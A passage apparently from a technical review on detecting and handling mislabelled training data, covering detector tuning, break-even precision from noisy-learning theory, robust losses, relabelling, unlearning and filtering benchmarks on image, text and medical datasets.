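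Vision-language models are not yet a safe replacement for human reviewers. In ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because they are hard for classifiers, two such models found errors in 4.0% of the labels, while a human annotator who did not see the labels found errors in 10%.

### Tuning a detector on verified labels

Checked examples can also help choose which epochs to include in the score. Pickler and colleagues trained each network for twice the normal time and saved its outputs throughout. They tried up to 1,250 ranges of epochs and chose the one that worked best on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, for which they knew which labels were wrong. They measured the result on the 90% of the data they had kept out of tuning. A practitioner also needs separate examples for measuring accuracy, because a detector looks better than it is on the examples used to tune it.

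Tuning improved the margin of averaged probabilities only slightly. On the noisier version of CIFAR-10N, tuning on 5% of the data lowered its false negative rate from 12.6% to 11.4%, and on Clothing1M it made no real difference. Tuning helped weaker scores more. For the mean loss on the same CIFAR-10N labels, tuning on only 1% of the data lowered the rate from 17.1% to 12.9%.

Tuning a detector on too few examples can make it worse. In the mushroom dataset, 1% of the training data is about 59 examples, and tuning the margin of averaged probabilities on them raised its false negative rate from 0.2% to 12.4%. In the larger image datasets, 1% is hundreds of examples or more. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that 100 to 500 labelled examples were enough to tune LEMoN on image captions. With fewer than that, it is safer to keep the default settings and use the checked examples to estimate precision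 and recall.

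## How accurate a detector must be to beat training on everything or a noise-robust method

A practitioner can estimate a detector's precision and recall by checking samples of the flagged and kept examples. Whether these estimates are high enough depends on how the practitioner would otherwise train the model. Ordinary training on the whole noisy dataset is easier to beat than a training method that tolerates wrong labels.

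### How many clean examples a noisy dataset is worth

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when labels flip at random. There are two classes, and each label is wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. The learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels.

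A rule disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. If R is the rule's true error rate, then

disagreement rate = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + R(1 − 2η)

With 20% noise, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 26%. The better rule still has fewer disagreements, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap reliably grows with one over the gap squared, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes the result as

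m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

With m examples, the chosen rule has a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Angluin and Laird use the example of a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers and wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that is right 80% of the time. If the official chooses among 1,000 rules, the formula gives about 580 travellers when all the training labels are correct, 1,600 when 20% are wrong, and 14,400 when 40% are wrong.

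By this formula, n noisy examples are worth about n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. A dataset with 20% noise is worth a clean dataset 36% of its size, and one with 40% noise is worth a clean dataset only 4% of its size.

### The break-even precision

Removing a flagged example makes the dataset smaller but may make it cleaner. Suppose the kept set currently has M examples, E of them mislabelled, so that η = E/M. Its value in clean examples is

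value = M(1 − 2η)² = (M − 2E)²/M

Now remove one more example, which is mislabelled with probability q. On average, M falls by 1 and E falls by q, so M − 2E changes by 2q − 1. For a large dataset, the value changes by about

2(1 − 2η)(2q − 1) + (1 − 2η)²

This is positive when

q > 1/4 + η/2

In a nearly clean dataset, removing a mislabelled example helps as much as adding three clean ones, while removing a correctly labelled example loses one clean example. Removal therefore helps only when more than one in four flagged examples is mislabelled. This threshold rises with the noise rate, from 26% at 2% noise to 35% at 20% and 45% at 40%.

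Since η is the noise rate in the current kept set, the threshold falls towards 25% as the detector removes errors. The probability q applies only to the next example on the list, so it can be much lower than the precision of the whole flagged set. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 examples and 600 are mislabelled, but only 30 of the last 200 are. The overall precision is 60%, yet those last 200 should stay in the training set because only 15% of them are mislabelled. Reviewers can check for this by examining a sample of examples near the cut-off.

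To assess a whole flagged set at once, combine the value with the amount of noise that removal leaves behind. As a fraction of the original n, the value after removal is

[1 − ηr/p − 2η(1 − r)]² / (1 − ηr/p)

The next table applies this to one noisy dataset and one fairly clean one.

| Noise rate | Recall | Precision | Examples kept | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.36n | 0.72n |
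| 2% | 80% | 20% | 92% | 0.922n | 0.904n |
| 2% | 80% | 40% | 96% | 0.922n | 0.944n |

In the first row, removal doubles the value of the dataset. In the second, the detector finds most of the errors but discards four correct examples for each error it finds, which slightly lowers the dataset's value. Doubling the precision turns this loss into a gain, but only of about 2% of n, because removing errors can't help much when only 2% of the labels are wrong.

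With more than two classes, the threshold depends on where the wrong labels go. If labellers only ever confuse cats with dogs, the learner still has to separate two classes, and the rule stays the same. Symmetric noise over K classes does less damage, because no single wrong label competes strongly with the right one. The factor 1 − 2η becomes 1 − ηK/(K − 1), and the same derivation gives

q > (K − 1)/(2K) + η/2

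With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the threshold is 55% instead of 35%.

### How far to trust the rule

The rule comes from an upper bound, so it gives enough examples but possibly far more than necessary. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For error-free data, Angluin and Laird give a separate formula, (1/ε) ln(N/δ), by which the customs official needs 54 travellers instead of 580. Perfectly clean data may therefore be worth more than the exchange rate suggests.

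The derivation also assumes that wrongly removed examples are typical. Real detectors tend to remove difficult examples and members of rare classes, whose loss harms the model most, so precision has to be higher than the threshold. The remaining label errors are also systematic, because the detector misses those that resemble correct labels.

The exchange rate does not apply to an attacker who can replace whole examples. Suppose two rules differ only on one kind of input, which makes up 5% of the data. An attacker who controls 4.8% of the training set can fill that share with inputs of this kind, all wrongly labelled. Both labels are then equally common for that input, so no one can tell which rule is right, however much data they have. Diochnos presents Kearns and Li's general proof that learning to within an error of ε is impossible once the attacker controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data.

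#### A check against real detectors

Jakubik and colleagues measured the precision and recall of several detectors, then trained networks with and without the flagged images. The label errors they added mostly swap similar classes, so the two-class formula is a natural choice. In the next table, "pruning" is confident learning's prune-by-noise-rate method, and "dropout" is the more precise version of their Monte Carlo dropout detector. The values are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

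| Dataset and noise | Detector | Precision | Recall | Value before → after | Test accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | pruning | 33.7% | 92.0% | 0.81n → 0.85n | 89.2% → 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | pruning | 14.1% | 89.6% | 0.81n → 0.66n | 69.6% → 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | dropout | 20.5% | 77.4% | 0.81n → 0.77n | 69.6% → 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | pruning | 24.5% | 90.8% | 0.64n → 0.59n | 66.3% → 66.1% |
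| CIFAR-100, 10% | dropout | 32.7% | 79.9% | 0.64n → 0.68n | 66.3% → 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | pruning | 37.9% | 90.6% | 0.36n → 0.45n | 58.6% → 63.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20% | pruning | 40.7% | 85.2% | 0.36n → 0.47n | 60.2% → 54.0% |

The formula predicts the direction of the change in five of the seven rows. On CIFAR-100 with 5% noise, the dropout detector raised accuracy slightly although its precision was below the 27.5% threshold, so the true break-even point there was probably between 14% and 20%. Wrong labels may harm a network that memorises them more than they harm the learner in the theory.

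The formula fails badly on Tiny-ImageNet. The added errors had hardly lowered accuracy there, so removing 42% of the images only left the network with less training data. Adding some extra noise and retraining is a quick way to check for this. If accuracy hardly changes, removing errors is unlikely to help much.

Brodley and Friedl's land-cover experiment is a clearer exception in the other direction, because at 3.5% noise their majority filter helped the nearest-neighbour classifier even though the filter's precision was only 18%. Such a classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, so a wrong label causes errors on every input close to it, while losing a correct example matters little if a similar one remains.

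### Methods that train on every example

To be worth using, a detector must lead to a better model than both ordinary training and methods that need no detector. The main alternatives of the second kind keep every example in the training set and limit the harm from wrong labels.

#### Robust losses

Ordinary cross-entropy produces the largest gradients for the labels to which the network gives the lowest probability. If the network gives a label probability p, the gradient on that label's logit has size 1 − p. A label with a probability of 1% therefore has a gradient of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, and many such labels are wrong.

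Robust losses weaken this reaction. One example is SCE (symmetric cross-entropy), which Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, describe as a combination of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. The reverse version swaps the roles of the prediction and the label:

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ p_k ln q_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and q_k is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. The logarithm of 0 is negative infinity, so programmers replace it with a fixed number, such as −4. The loss is then 4(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the given label, so it cannot exceed 4. The size of its gradient on the label's logit is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% but only about 0.04 when p is 1%.

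A network trained on reverse cross-entropy alone would also learn little from difficult examples with correct labels. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) keeps some ordinary cross-entropy so that the network still learns them.

#### Loss correction with a noise matrix

Loss correction uses a matrix T, where T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is given label j. The network predicts the probability of each true class, and multiplying these probabilities by T gives the probability of each label. The training loss compares the result with the given label.

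Suppose 45% of cats are labelled "dog", and the network assigns an image a 100% probability of being a cat. The matrix converts this to a 55% probability that the label is "cat" and a 45% probability that it is "dog". If the given label is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would be infinite. The network can keep predicting "cat" because the matrix accounts for the mislabelling.

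Loss correction requires only an estimate of how often each kind of labelling error occurs, not which labels are wrong. Confident learning estimates much the same error rates, but uses them to decide which examples to flag. The matrix of these rates, T, is hard to estimate. Two of the methods that Ma and colleagues tested, T-Revision and VolMinNet, estimate it during training. T-Revision adjusts an initial estimate, and VolMinNet selects the most compact matrix that fits the labels. Both assume that the error rates depend only on the class. When Ma and colleagues added symmetric noise to a set of medical images, VolMinNet's estimates became much worse above 50% noise, and accuracy fell too.

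#### Early-learning regularisation

Early-learning regularisation is meant to preserve what the network learns before it memorises wrong labels. CDR, the version that Ma and colleagues tested, separates the weights that matter for fitting correct labels from those that mostly help to fit wrong ones, and suppresses updates to the second group. Other versions penalise predictions that move away from the network's earlier ones.

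#### Early stopping

The simplest alternative is to train normally and keep a version of the network from before it memorises many of the wrong labels. A common way to choose that version is to measure accuracy on held-out examples after every epoch and keep the network with the highest accuracy. This requires no estimate of the noise and no change to the loss, so a detector should at least beat it to be worth using.

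Ma and colleagues report that early stopping greatly improved ordinary training on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. With 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training scored an average of 52.3% over the last five epochs, but 93.0% at the epoch chosen for its accuracy on a noisy validation set. Comparing a detector only with the 52.3% figure would greatly overstate its usefulness.

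### Finding the threshold by simulation

The break-even rule covers only ordinary training, and no simple formula gives the precision needed to beat a robust loss or early stopping. Simulated detectors can find it by experiment. The procedure needs a dataset with trustworthy labels that resembles the real one:

1. Add label errors at the estimated noise rate, using the kind of noise expected in the real data.
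2. Choose a recall r and a precision p. Flag a random share r of the N examples' ηN errors, then flag ηrN(1 − p)/p correctly labelled examples as well.
3. Remove the flagged examples, train the network several times from different starting weights, and average its accuracy on correctly labelled test data.
4. Repeat this for other values of p and r.
5. Train each alternative method on the whole noisy dataset, with the same rule for choosing the epoch and the same effort spent on tuning.
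6. For each recall, plot accuracy against precision and find where the curve crosses the accuracy of the best alternative.

For example, if 20% of 50,000 training examples are mislabelled, a simulated detector with 80% recall and 50% precision flags 8,000 mislabelled examples and 8,000 correctly labelled ones. Suppose that, at the same recall, the network scores 84% when precision is 40% and 88% when it is 60%, while a robust loss scores 87% on the full dataset. By linear interpolation, the network reaches 87% at a precision of 55%. A real detector with 80% recall would therefore need a precision above 55% to beat the robust loss.

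Flagging correct examples at random in step 2 relies on the same favourable assumption as the break-even rule. Flagging correct examples with a high loss is more realistic, because real detectors make most of their mistakes on those examples. Running both versions shows how much more precise a detector must be when the correct examples it removes are hard.

The value formula gives an estimate that takes less computation. It requires training ordinary networks on correctly labelled subsets of different sizes to find the size at which they match the alternative. Suppose a robust loss on the noisy data does as well as ordinary training on 0.7n clean examples. With 20% noise and precision and recall both equal to p, the value after removal is 0.2(1 + p)²n, which reaches 0.7n when p is 87%. Ordinary training on all the data has a value of 0.36n, which removal matches when p is only 34%. A detector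 with p between 34% and 87% would therefore beat ordinary training but not be worth running, because the robust loss would do better.

### What happens when the detector misses errors

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues simulated detectors that differed only in recall. They corrupted part of a training set, removed a random 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the corrupted examples, and retrained on the rest each time. The simulated detectors never flagged a correct example, so precision was always 100%.

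In the first test, half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10 had their labels swapped, which corrupted 10% of the dataset. Accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily as the developer found more of the errors, roughly as the value formula predicts for these two classes. At first, their labels are random and have no value for telling cats from dogs. Removing half of the errors leaves 33% noise among cats and dogs, and the remaining examples are worth as much as a clean set 8% the size of the original set of cats and dogs. Removing 80% of the errors leaves 17% noise and raises that figure to 27%, and removing all of them raises it to 50%.

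In the second test, a backdoor attack, Goel and colleagues added a few white pixels to 500 of the 50,000 images and gave them all the same label. Retraining did not remove the backdoor at all when the developer had found less than 80% of the attacked images. With 80% found, 100 attacked images remain, which is only 0.2% of the training set, but they all train the network on the same pattern. A detector therefore needs very high recall against backdoors. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether the backdoor is gone, because ordinary images don't contain the pattern.

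The missed errors in both tests were a random sample of all the errors. A real detector tends to miss the errors that look most plausible, so its results could be worse than these at the same recall. Goel and colleagues also leave false alarms to future work, so their experiment gives no threshold for precision.

#### Repairing the model after training

Goel and colleagues also tested methods that change a trained network without retraining it from scratch. One of these, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the flagged examples than for the rest. It largely removed the backdoor even when the developer had found only 10% of the attacked images, because a small number of weights linked the white pixels to the wrong label. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 percentage points on average. It did not help at all with the swapped cats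 and dogs, probably because that confusion is spread over many weights.

*SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) avoids having to find the wrong labels. The method picks about 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss, records the network's internal activations on them, and adjusts the weights so that the network relies mainly on the patterns in those activations. On CIFAR-10 with 25% symmetric noise, this raised a standard network's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Finding 1,000 examples that are almost certainly labelled correctly is much easier than splitting the whole dataset accurately, so the method can work with a loss ranking that would make a poor detector.

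### Comparing the methods on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods in LNMBench, a benchmark that uses seven medical datasets. Four are small-loss methods derived from Co-teaching. Two others, DivideMix and DISC, also select examples but continue to use the unselected ones with labels the network predicts. The remaining four are two loss-correction methods (T-Revision and VolMinNet), a robust loss (SCE) and CDR.

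The benchmark tests complete training methods instead of separate detectors and does not include confident learning, but it still shows whether selecting examples beats the alternatives when the noise is realistic. To imitate human errors on PathMNIST, Ma and colleagues used a trained network to choose a plausible wrong label for each image. The next table gives test accuracy at the epoch chosen on noisy validation data and, after the slash, the average over the last five epochs.

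| Method | 20% instance-dependent noise | 50% instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.4% / 86.0% | 76.3% / 56.5% |
| SCE | 95.1% / 87.4% | 90.4% / 56.2% |
| CDR | 94.8% / 89.3% | 81.7% / 59.1% |
| VolMinNet | 90.8% / 84.6% | 72.2% / 54.0% |
| Co-teaching | 90.3% / 90.5% | 89.6% / 86.5% |
| DivideMix | 92.9% / 90.3% | 88.4% / 82.4% |

Co-teaching has the best results in the table over the last five epochs at both noise rates. Ma and colleagues base their overall ranking on these figures, and they rank Co-teaching and DISC highest. With early stopping, however, ordinary training scores three points higher than Co-teaching at 20% noise. At 50% noise, also with early stopping, selecting examples clearly beats ordinary training, but SCE does as well as Co-teaching without selecting any.

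#### Real labelling errors

Three of the datasets contain real labelling errors made by people or software. In DRTiD, community health workers graded the 1,600 training photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease, and experts agreed on the grades of the test images. Kaggle DR+ is a larger set of retinal photographs. CheXpert contains chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from radiologists' reports.

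| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.4% / 46.4% | 67.2% / 65.6% | 34.3% / 37.1% |
| SCE | 55.1% / 56.0% | 65.5% / 65.9% | 38.2% / 40.5% |
| CDR | 52.6% / 50.8% | 67.5% / 67.9% | 35.8% / 38.0% |
| VolMinNet | 47.7% / 47.5% | 57.4% / 54.2% | 39.4% / 28.6% |
| Co-teaching | 36.9% / 38.3% | 62.8% / 62.4% | 35.8% / 35.3% |
| DivideMix | 52.7% / 41.1% | 67.4% / 54.0% | 33.6% / 21.2% |

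On DRTiD, ordinary training with early stopping beat all ten methods, and Co-teaching was more than 20 points behind. On Kaggle DR+, CDR and DivideMix only matched ordinary training. On CheXpert, SCE and VolMinNet beat ordinary training by four to five points, although its accuracy varied by about three points between runs.

Co-teaching did badly on DRTiD partly because of rare classes. It was about as accurate as ordinary training on the three mildest grades but failed completely on the two most severe. Ma and colleagues studied the same problem in more detail on DermaMNIST, which has about 10,000 skin lesion images in seven very uneven classes. With 20% noise, Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes because their losses were higher than those of most mislabelled images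 in the dataset, and it never recognised those classes afterwards.

The break-even rule gives a discarded image of a rare lesion the same value as one of the most common kind, so it would not account for lost accuracy on rare classes. Overall accuracy can hide this loss too. When Ma and colleagues made the class sizes in PathMNIST artificially uneven, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the rare classes. A comparison between a detector and an alternative should therefore also include the accuracy on each class.

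Ma and colleagues then gave DISC a separate selection threshold for each class, added reverse cross-entropy, and softened the labels early in training. Its accuracy on DRTiD over the last five epochs rose from 45.2% to 57.2%. At the epoch chosen on validation data, it reached 58.2%, still slightly below ordinary training. They made all three changes together, so we can't tell from these results how much the separate thresholds contributed.

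#### Whether the methods knew the noise rate

The small-loss methods in the benchmark used the known noise rate to decide how many examples to keep. This gave them an advantage on the datasets with added noise, since practitioners rarely know the rate. Ma and colleagues do not explain how they set the rate for the three datasets with real errors. They think methods that depend on the noise rate have limited practical value.

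Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, make the same criticism of Co-teaching and point out that loss correction also requires known or estimated error rates. Their method sets its thresholds from each batch. For every class, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities that the network gives to that label, and keeps the examples that are at least one standard deviation above the mean. The method needs no noise rate, but it discards many correct examples in every batch.

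In the theory, the noise rate η is easy to estimate because it is the share of labels that differ from the correct rule's predictions. This fails when a network has memorised its training labels, because its predictions then match almost all of them. With two classes and random flips, the network's predictions differ from held-out noisy labels at a rate of η + R(1 − 2η), where R is its error rate on the true labels. This rate is an upper limit on η and approaches η as the network improves. A fair comparison would give the small-loss methods an estimate like this one instead of the true noise rate.

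## Removing, relabelling or keeping the flagged examples

Most of the experiments so far removed the examples that the detector flagged. Practitioners can also relabel them, keep the inputs without their labels, give them less weight in training, or correct a model that has already trained on them. The best choice depends partly on which mistakes the detector makes, because wrongly flagging a correctly labelled example does much more damage under some of these treatments than under others.

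### What a false alarm costs

Removing a flagged example whose label was right loses one good example. If an expert checks the example instead, the label stays right and only the expert's time is lost. If a program switches the label to another class, it creates a new error. A mislabelled example that the detector misses usually stays in the training set with its wrong label, however the flagged examples are handled.

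Angluin and Laird's formula lets us compare these treatments by treating n examples with noise rate η as equivalent to about n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. The next table applies it to 50,000 examples in two classes, 10,000 of them mislabelled, and assumes that the expert makes no mistakes.

| Treatment | Precision 90%, recall 90% | Precision 45%, recall 90% | Precision 90%, recall 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
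| Keep everything unchanged | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Remove the flagged examples | 36,100 | 26,100 | 25,700 |
| Switch their labels | 42,300 | 13,500 | 28,900 |
| Have an expert relabel them | 46,100 | 46,100 | 30,400 |
| *Examples the expert has to check* | *10,000* | *20,000* | *5,000* |

Halving the precision doubles the expert's work but does not affect the result of expert relabelling. It also lowers the value of removal by more than a quarter and makes switching labels automatically worse than doing nothing. Halving the recall reduces the benefit of every treatment, especially expert relabelling.

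Real experts make mistakes, and Pickler and colleagues warn that relabelling may leave errors in place or introduce new ones. If the expert gives a wrong label to 5% of the examples checked, 500 of the 10,000 flagged examples in the first column end up mislabelled, and 1,000 of the 20,000 in the second. False alarms then reduce accuracy somewhat, as well as taking time to check.

George and colleagues tested expert relabelling on text and tabular data by giving the 10% most suspicious examples their true labels. On most datasets, this improved the trained model more than relabelling a random 10%.

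### Relabelling with a model

When checking by hand is too expensive, a model can choose the new labels. Suppose it changes a fraction F of all labels. Let p be the share of the changed labels that were wrong before, and a the share that are right afterwards. Then

noise after relabelling = η + F(1 − a − p)

Relabelling therefore lowers the noise rate only if a + p is greater than 1. With two classes, changing a wrong label always gives the right one, so a equals p and more than half of the changes must be correct. With more classes, a can be lower than p, because the model may replace one wrong label with another.

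In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, automatic relabelling sometimes added more label errors than it removed. They started with 20% instance-dependent noise and used Docta, which compares each example with its neighbours. On a two-class dataset of computer code, replacing suspect labels with the majority label among the neighbours raised the noise rate to 42.6%. A version of Docta that ranks the possible labels raised it to 38.9%, because only 24% of its changes were right. On CIFAR-100, both methods raised the noise rate to about 32.5%.

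Their own tool, Relabeler, also considers how people tend to mislabel each class. For each possible true class, it multiplies the probability that the input belongs to that class by the probability that an example of that class would receive the given label, then chooses the class with the largest product. Suppose an image labelled "dog" has a 50% probability of being a cat, 40% of being a wolf and 10% of being a dog, and labellers give the label "dog" to 5% of such cats, 30% of such wolves and 90% of such dogs. The products are 0.025 for cat, 0.12 for wolf and 0.09 for dog, so Relabeler would choose "wolf", although the classifier gives "cat" the highest probability.

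Using the classifier alone raised the noise rate on the code dataset to 30.8%, while the full method left it at 19.9%. Nguyen and colleagues also report that only 33% of the full method's changes were right. With two classes, that should have raised the noise rate. On AG News, a set of news articles in four classes, a classifier's accuracy rose from 71.2% when trained on the noisy labels to about 73% after relabelling with Docta and 75.5% with Relabeler. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether removing the same articles would have worked as well.

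### Keeping the inputs without their labels

A mislabelled photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, and a network can learn from it without its label. Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, use it to avoid throwing away the flagged inputs. After some ordinary training on the whole dataset, their method trains two networks as follows:

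1. Each network fits a mixture of two Gaussian curves to its losses, which gives every example a probability w that its label is right. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose them. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other one's selection.
2. For a labelled example, the training target is a blend of the label and the network's own prediction: target = w · label + (1 − w) · prediction.
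3. For an unlabelled example, the target is the average prediction of both networks on two randomly distorted copies of the image.
4. The method sharpens every target by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1.
5. It blends random pairs of images, along with their targets, and trains the network on the blends.

Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog". If the mixture model flags the image and the two networks give "cat" probabilities of 90% and 70%, the average is 80%, which sharpening raises to 94%. The network then trains on the image almost as if its label were "cat". If the mixture model does not flag the image and sets w to 0.9, the target is 92% "dog" before sharpening and 99% after, even when the network predicts "cat" with 80% probability.

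Missed errors are therefore more harmful than false alarms in this method. A correctly labelled image of a dog that loses its label gets it back if the networks classify it correctly. A missed error tends to stay in the labelled set, although the exchange between the two networks reduces this tendency, as in Co-teaching. It makes sense to flag generously, as long as enough labelled examples remain in every class.

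The method depends on the networks' predictions, so it can reinforce their mistakes. If both networks classify a wolf as a dog, the target trains them to keep doing so. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) describes a later method, Robust LR, which tries to reduce this problem by estimating how confident each prediction is. Asymmetric noise causes problems earlier, because the networks may fit the wrong labels during initial training. Most losses are then close to zero, and the mixture model cannot separate correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones. Li, Socher and Hoi address this by penalising very confident predictions in that phase.

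Ma and colleagues tested DivideMix on three medical datasets with real labelling errors, and it did no better than ordinary training with early stopping. Keeping the flagged examples as unlabelled inputs does not make up for a poor split between clean and mislabelled examples.

### Giving suspect examples less weight

Removal discards an example just above the cut-off but keeps one just below it at full weight. Down-weighting instead multiplies the loss of each suspect example by a number between 0 and 1, so a correctly labelled example flagged by mistake loses only part of its influence.

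The reasoning behind Angluin and Laird's formula also suggests that, with two classes, an example with probability q of being mislabelled should get a weight proportional to 1 − 2q. It is then worth (1 − 2q)² clean examples. If 25% of a flagged set is mislabelled, its examples should get half the weight of examples whose labels are certain, and removing 20,000 of them would lose the equivalent of 5,000 clean examples. If 45% is mislabelled, the relative weight should be 0.1, and removing 20,000 would lose the equivalent of only 200.

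Down-weighting is therefore most useful when the detector has low precision. But it requires a fairly accurate estimate of q, which raw detector scores do not provide. George and colleagues discuss biquality learning, a related approach that trains on a trusted and an untrusted set and can reweight or relabel each untrusted example. They warn that wrong labels in the trusted set could seriously harm these methods, so missed errors are the greater danger here too.

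### Correcting a trained model

Sometimes the errors come to light only after a large model has finished training. Unlearning methods try to undo the effect of the flagged examples without training from the beginning. de Santana and Cordeiro compared five of them, each with ten epochs of further training:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the kept examples only.
- Random labelling gives each flagged example a random label, then trains on these and the kept examples together.
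- NegGrad changes the weights so that the loss on the flagged examples rises, and does not use the kept examples.
- SalUn also raises the loss on the flagged examples, but only by changing the weights that matter most for them. It uses the other weights to preserve performance on the kept examples.
- MUNBa looks for a change at each step that balances forgetting the flagged examples against fitting the kept ones.

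The next table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise and on Food-101N, along with the running time on Food-101N. For both datasets, the methods were given correct information about which labels were wrong.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Food-101N | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.4% | 71.3% | – |
| Retraining on the kept examples | 93.3% | 74.2% | 422 minutes |
| Fine-tuning | 92.8% | 72.8% | 36 minutes |
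| Random labelling | 92.4% | 73.1% | 41 minutes |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.9% | 45 minutes |
| MUNBa | 92.2% | 72.8% | 91 minutes |
| NegGrad | 89.5% | 71.2% | 9 minutes |

All the methods except NegGrad recovered most of the accuracy that retraining recovered on CIFAR-10, and at least half of it on Food-101N. The differences between them on Food-101N are too small to interpret, because each result comes from a single run. Random labelling and SalUn did best with instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 50% instance-dependent noise, random labelling came within about three percentage points of retraining's accuracy and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.1. MUNBa had a clear advantage only on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise.

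To imitate a detector with imperfect recall, de Santana and Cordeiro gave the methods only some of the mislabelled examples. Accuracy rose steadily as this share increased from 25% to 100%. They did not test false alarms, where correctly labelled examples are flagged. False alarms should do little harm in fine-tuning, since the network has already learned from these examples and only stops training on them. Random labelling is riskier because, with ten classes, a correctly labelled example has a 90% chance of getting a wrong label.

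### How often filtering helps

Removal is the simplest treatment and the one researchers have tested most. George and colleagues ran the largest comparison, which covers 19 text and tabular datasets and about three million trained models. They used various detectors to rank the examples in each dataset, removed up to 90% of the examples, and trained a new classifier, either a linear model or boosted decision trees, on the rest. They mainly measured the loss on correctly labelled test data and compared it with the loss after no filtering and after perfect filtering.

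The experiments used two kinds of noise. The first was uniform noise, with 30% of the examples given a random label. The second came from imperfect labelling rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Several rules vote on each label, and errors are more common where the rules disagree or fit the data badly. The resulting noise is instance-dependent, similar to what companies get when they label data automatically.

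George and colleagues found that removing every mislabelled example and nothing else consistently beat training on all the data. Filtering with real detectors helped most of the time, provided that the researchers chose the cut-off and other settings on correctly labelled validation data. A few detectors did no better than removing examples at random or not filtering at all.

Chibane and colleagues later tested four detectors on the same 19 datasets with noise from labelling rules. With clean validation data available, filtering lowered the test loss in 39 of the 76 combinations of detector and dataset, made no difference to two decimal places in 35, and raised it in 2.

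Filtering worked better on uniform noise than on noise from labelling rules. George and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the rules' errors, which a model can't easily distinguish from real patterns in the data. But the noise rates also differed. Fifteen of the 19 datasets have only two classes, so half of their random labels are right and only 15% of all their labels are wrong. The labelling rules got about 25% wrong on average. George and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a detector's performance on one kind of noise and on the other, so a test with uniform noise is a poor guide to performance on real errors.

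When George and colleagues chose the settings on validation data with the same kind of errors as the training data, filtering gave no improvement over training on everything. The best cut-off on such data was often zero, meaning no filtering, because a model that reproduces the errors scores well on labels that contain them. They consider this a basic flaw of filtering. Someone with enough clean examples to choose a cut-off could train on those examples directly.

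After filtering, the best classifiers needed less regularisation (restrictions that stop a model from fitting its training labels too closely). Someone who filters a dataset should therefore tune the final model again, because reusing the settings from the noisy dataset could hide part of the benefit.

Li and colleagues found much larger and more consistent gains with images. Removing the examples that their gradient-based detector flagged raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 percentage points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by at most two points. However, the conditions were very favourable to removal. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 94% to 98% of the flagged examples were mislabelled. The networks used for comparison had also memorised nearly all the wrong labels, so early stopping would have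 reduced the gains.

#### Calibration before filtering

Chibane and colleagues found that calibrating the base model whose probabilities the detector uses also improves the classifier trained on the filtered data. The improvement was significant for all four detectors. After calibration with isotonic regression, filtering lowered the test loss compared with no filtering in 60 of the 76 combinations, made no difference in 14 and raised the loss in 2. Without calibration, filtering lowered the loss in 39.

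Calibration helped most on datasets where ordinary filtering had hardly worked. On a set of Amazon reviews, the loss was 0.63 without filtering and 0.58 after filtering by the averaged logit margin. Calibration lowered it to 0.34, almost the same as with perfect filtering (0.33). On several other datasets, calibration made no difference.

A few dozen correctly labelled examples were enough for calibration to help, and using more than a few hundred added little. When the calibration labels contained errors, results were about as likely to get worse as to improve. Calibrating on noisy labels is therefore fairly safe, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

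### Losing the most useful examples

Detection precision and recall give every example equal weight. George and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well a detector ranked the examples and how good the final classifier was. One explanation is that detectors tend to flag correctly labelled examples that are especially useful for training.

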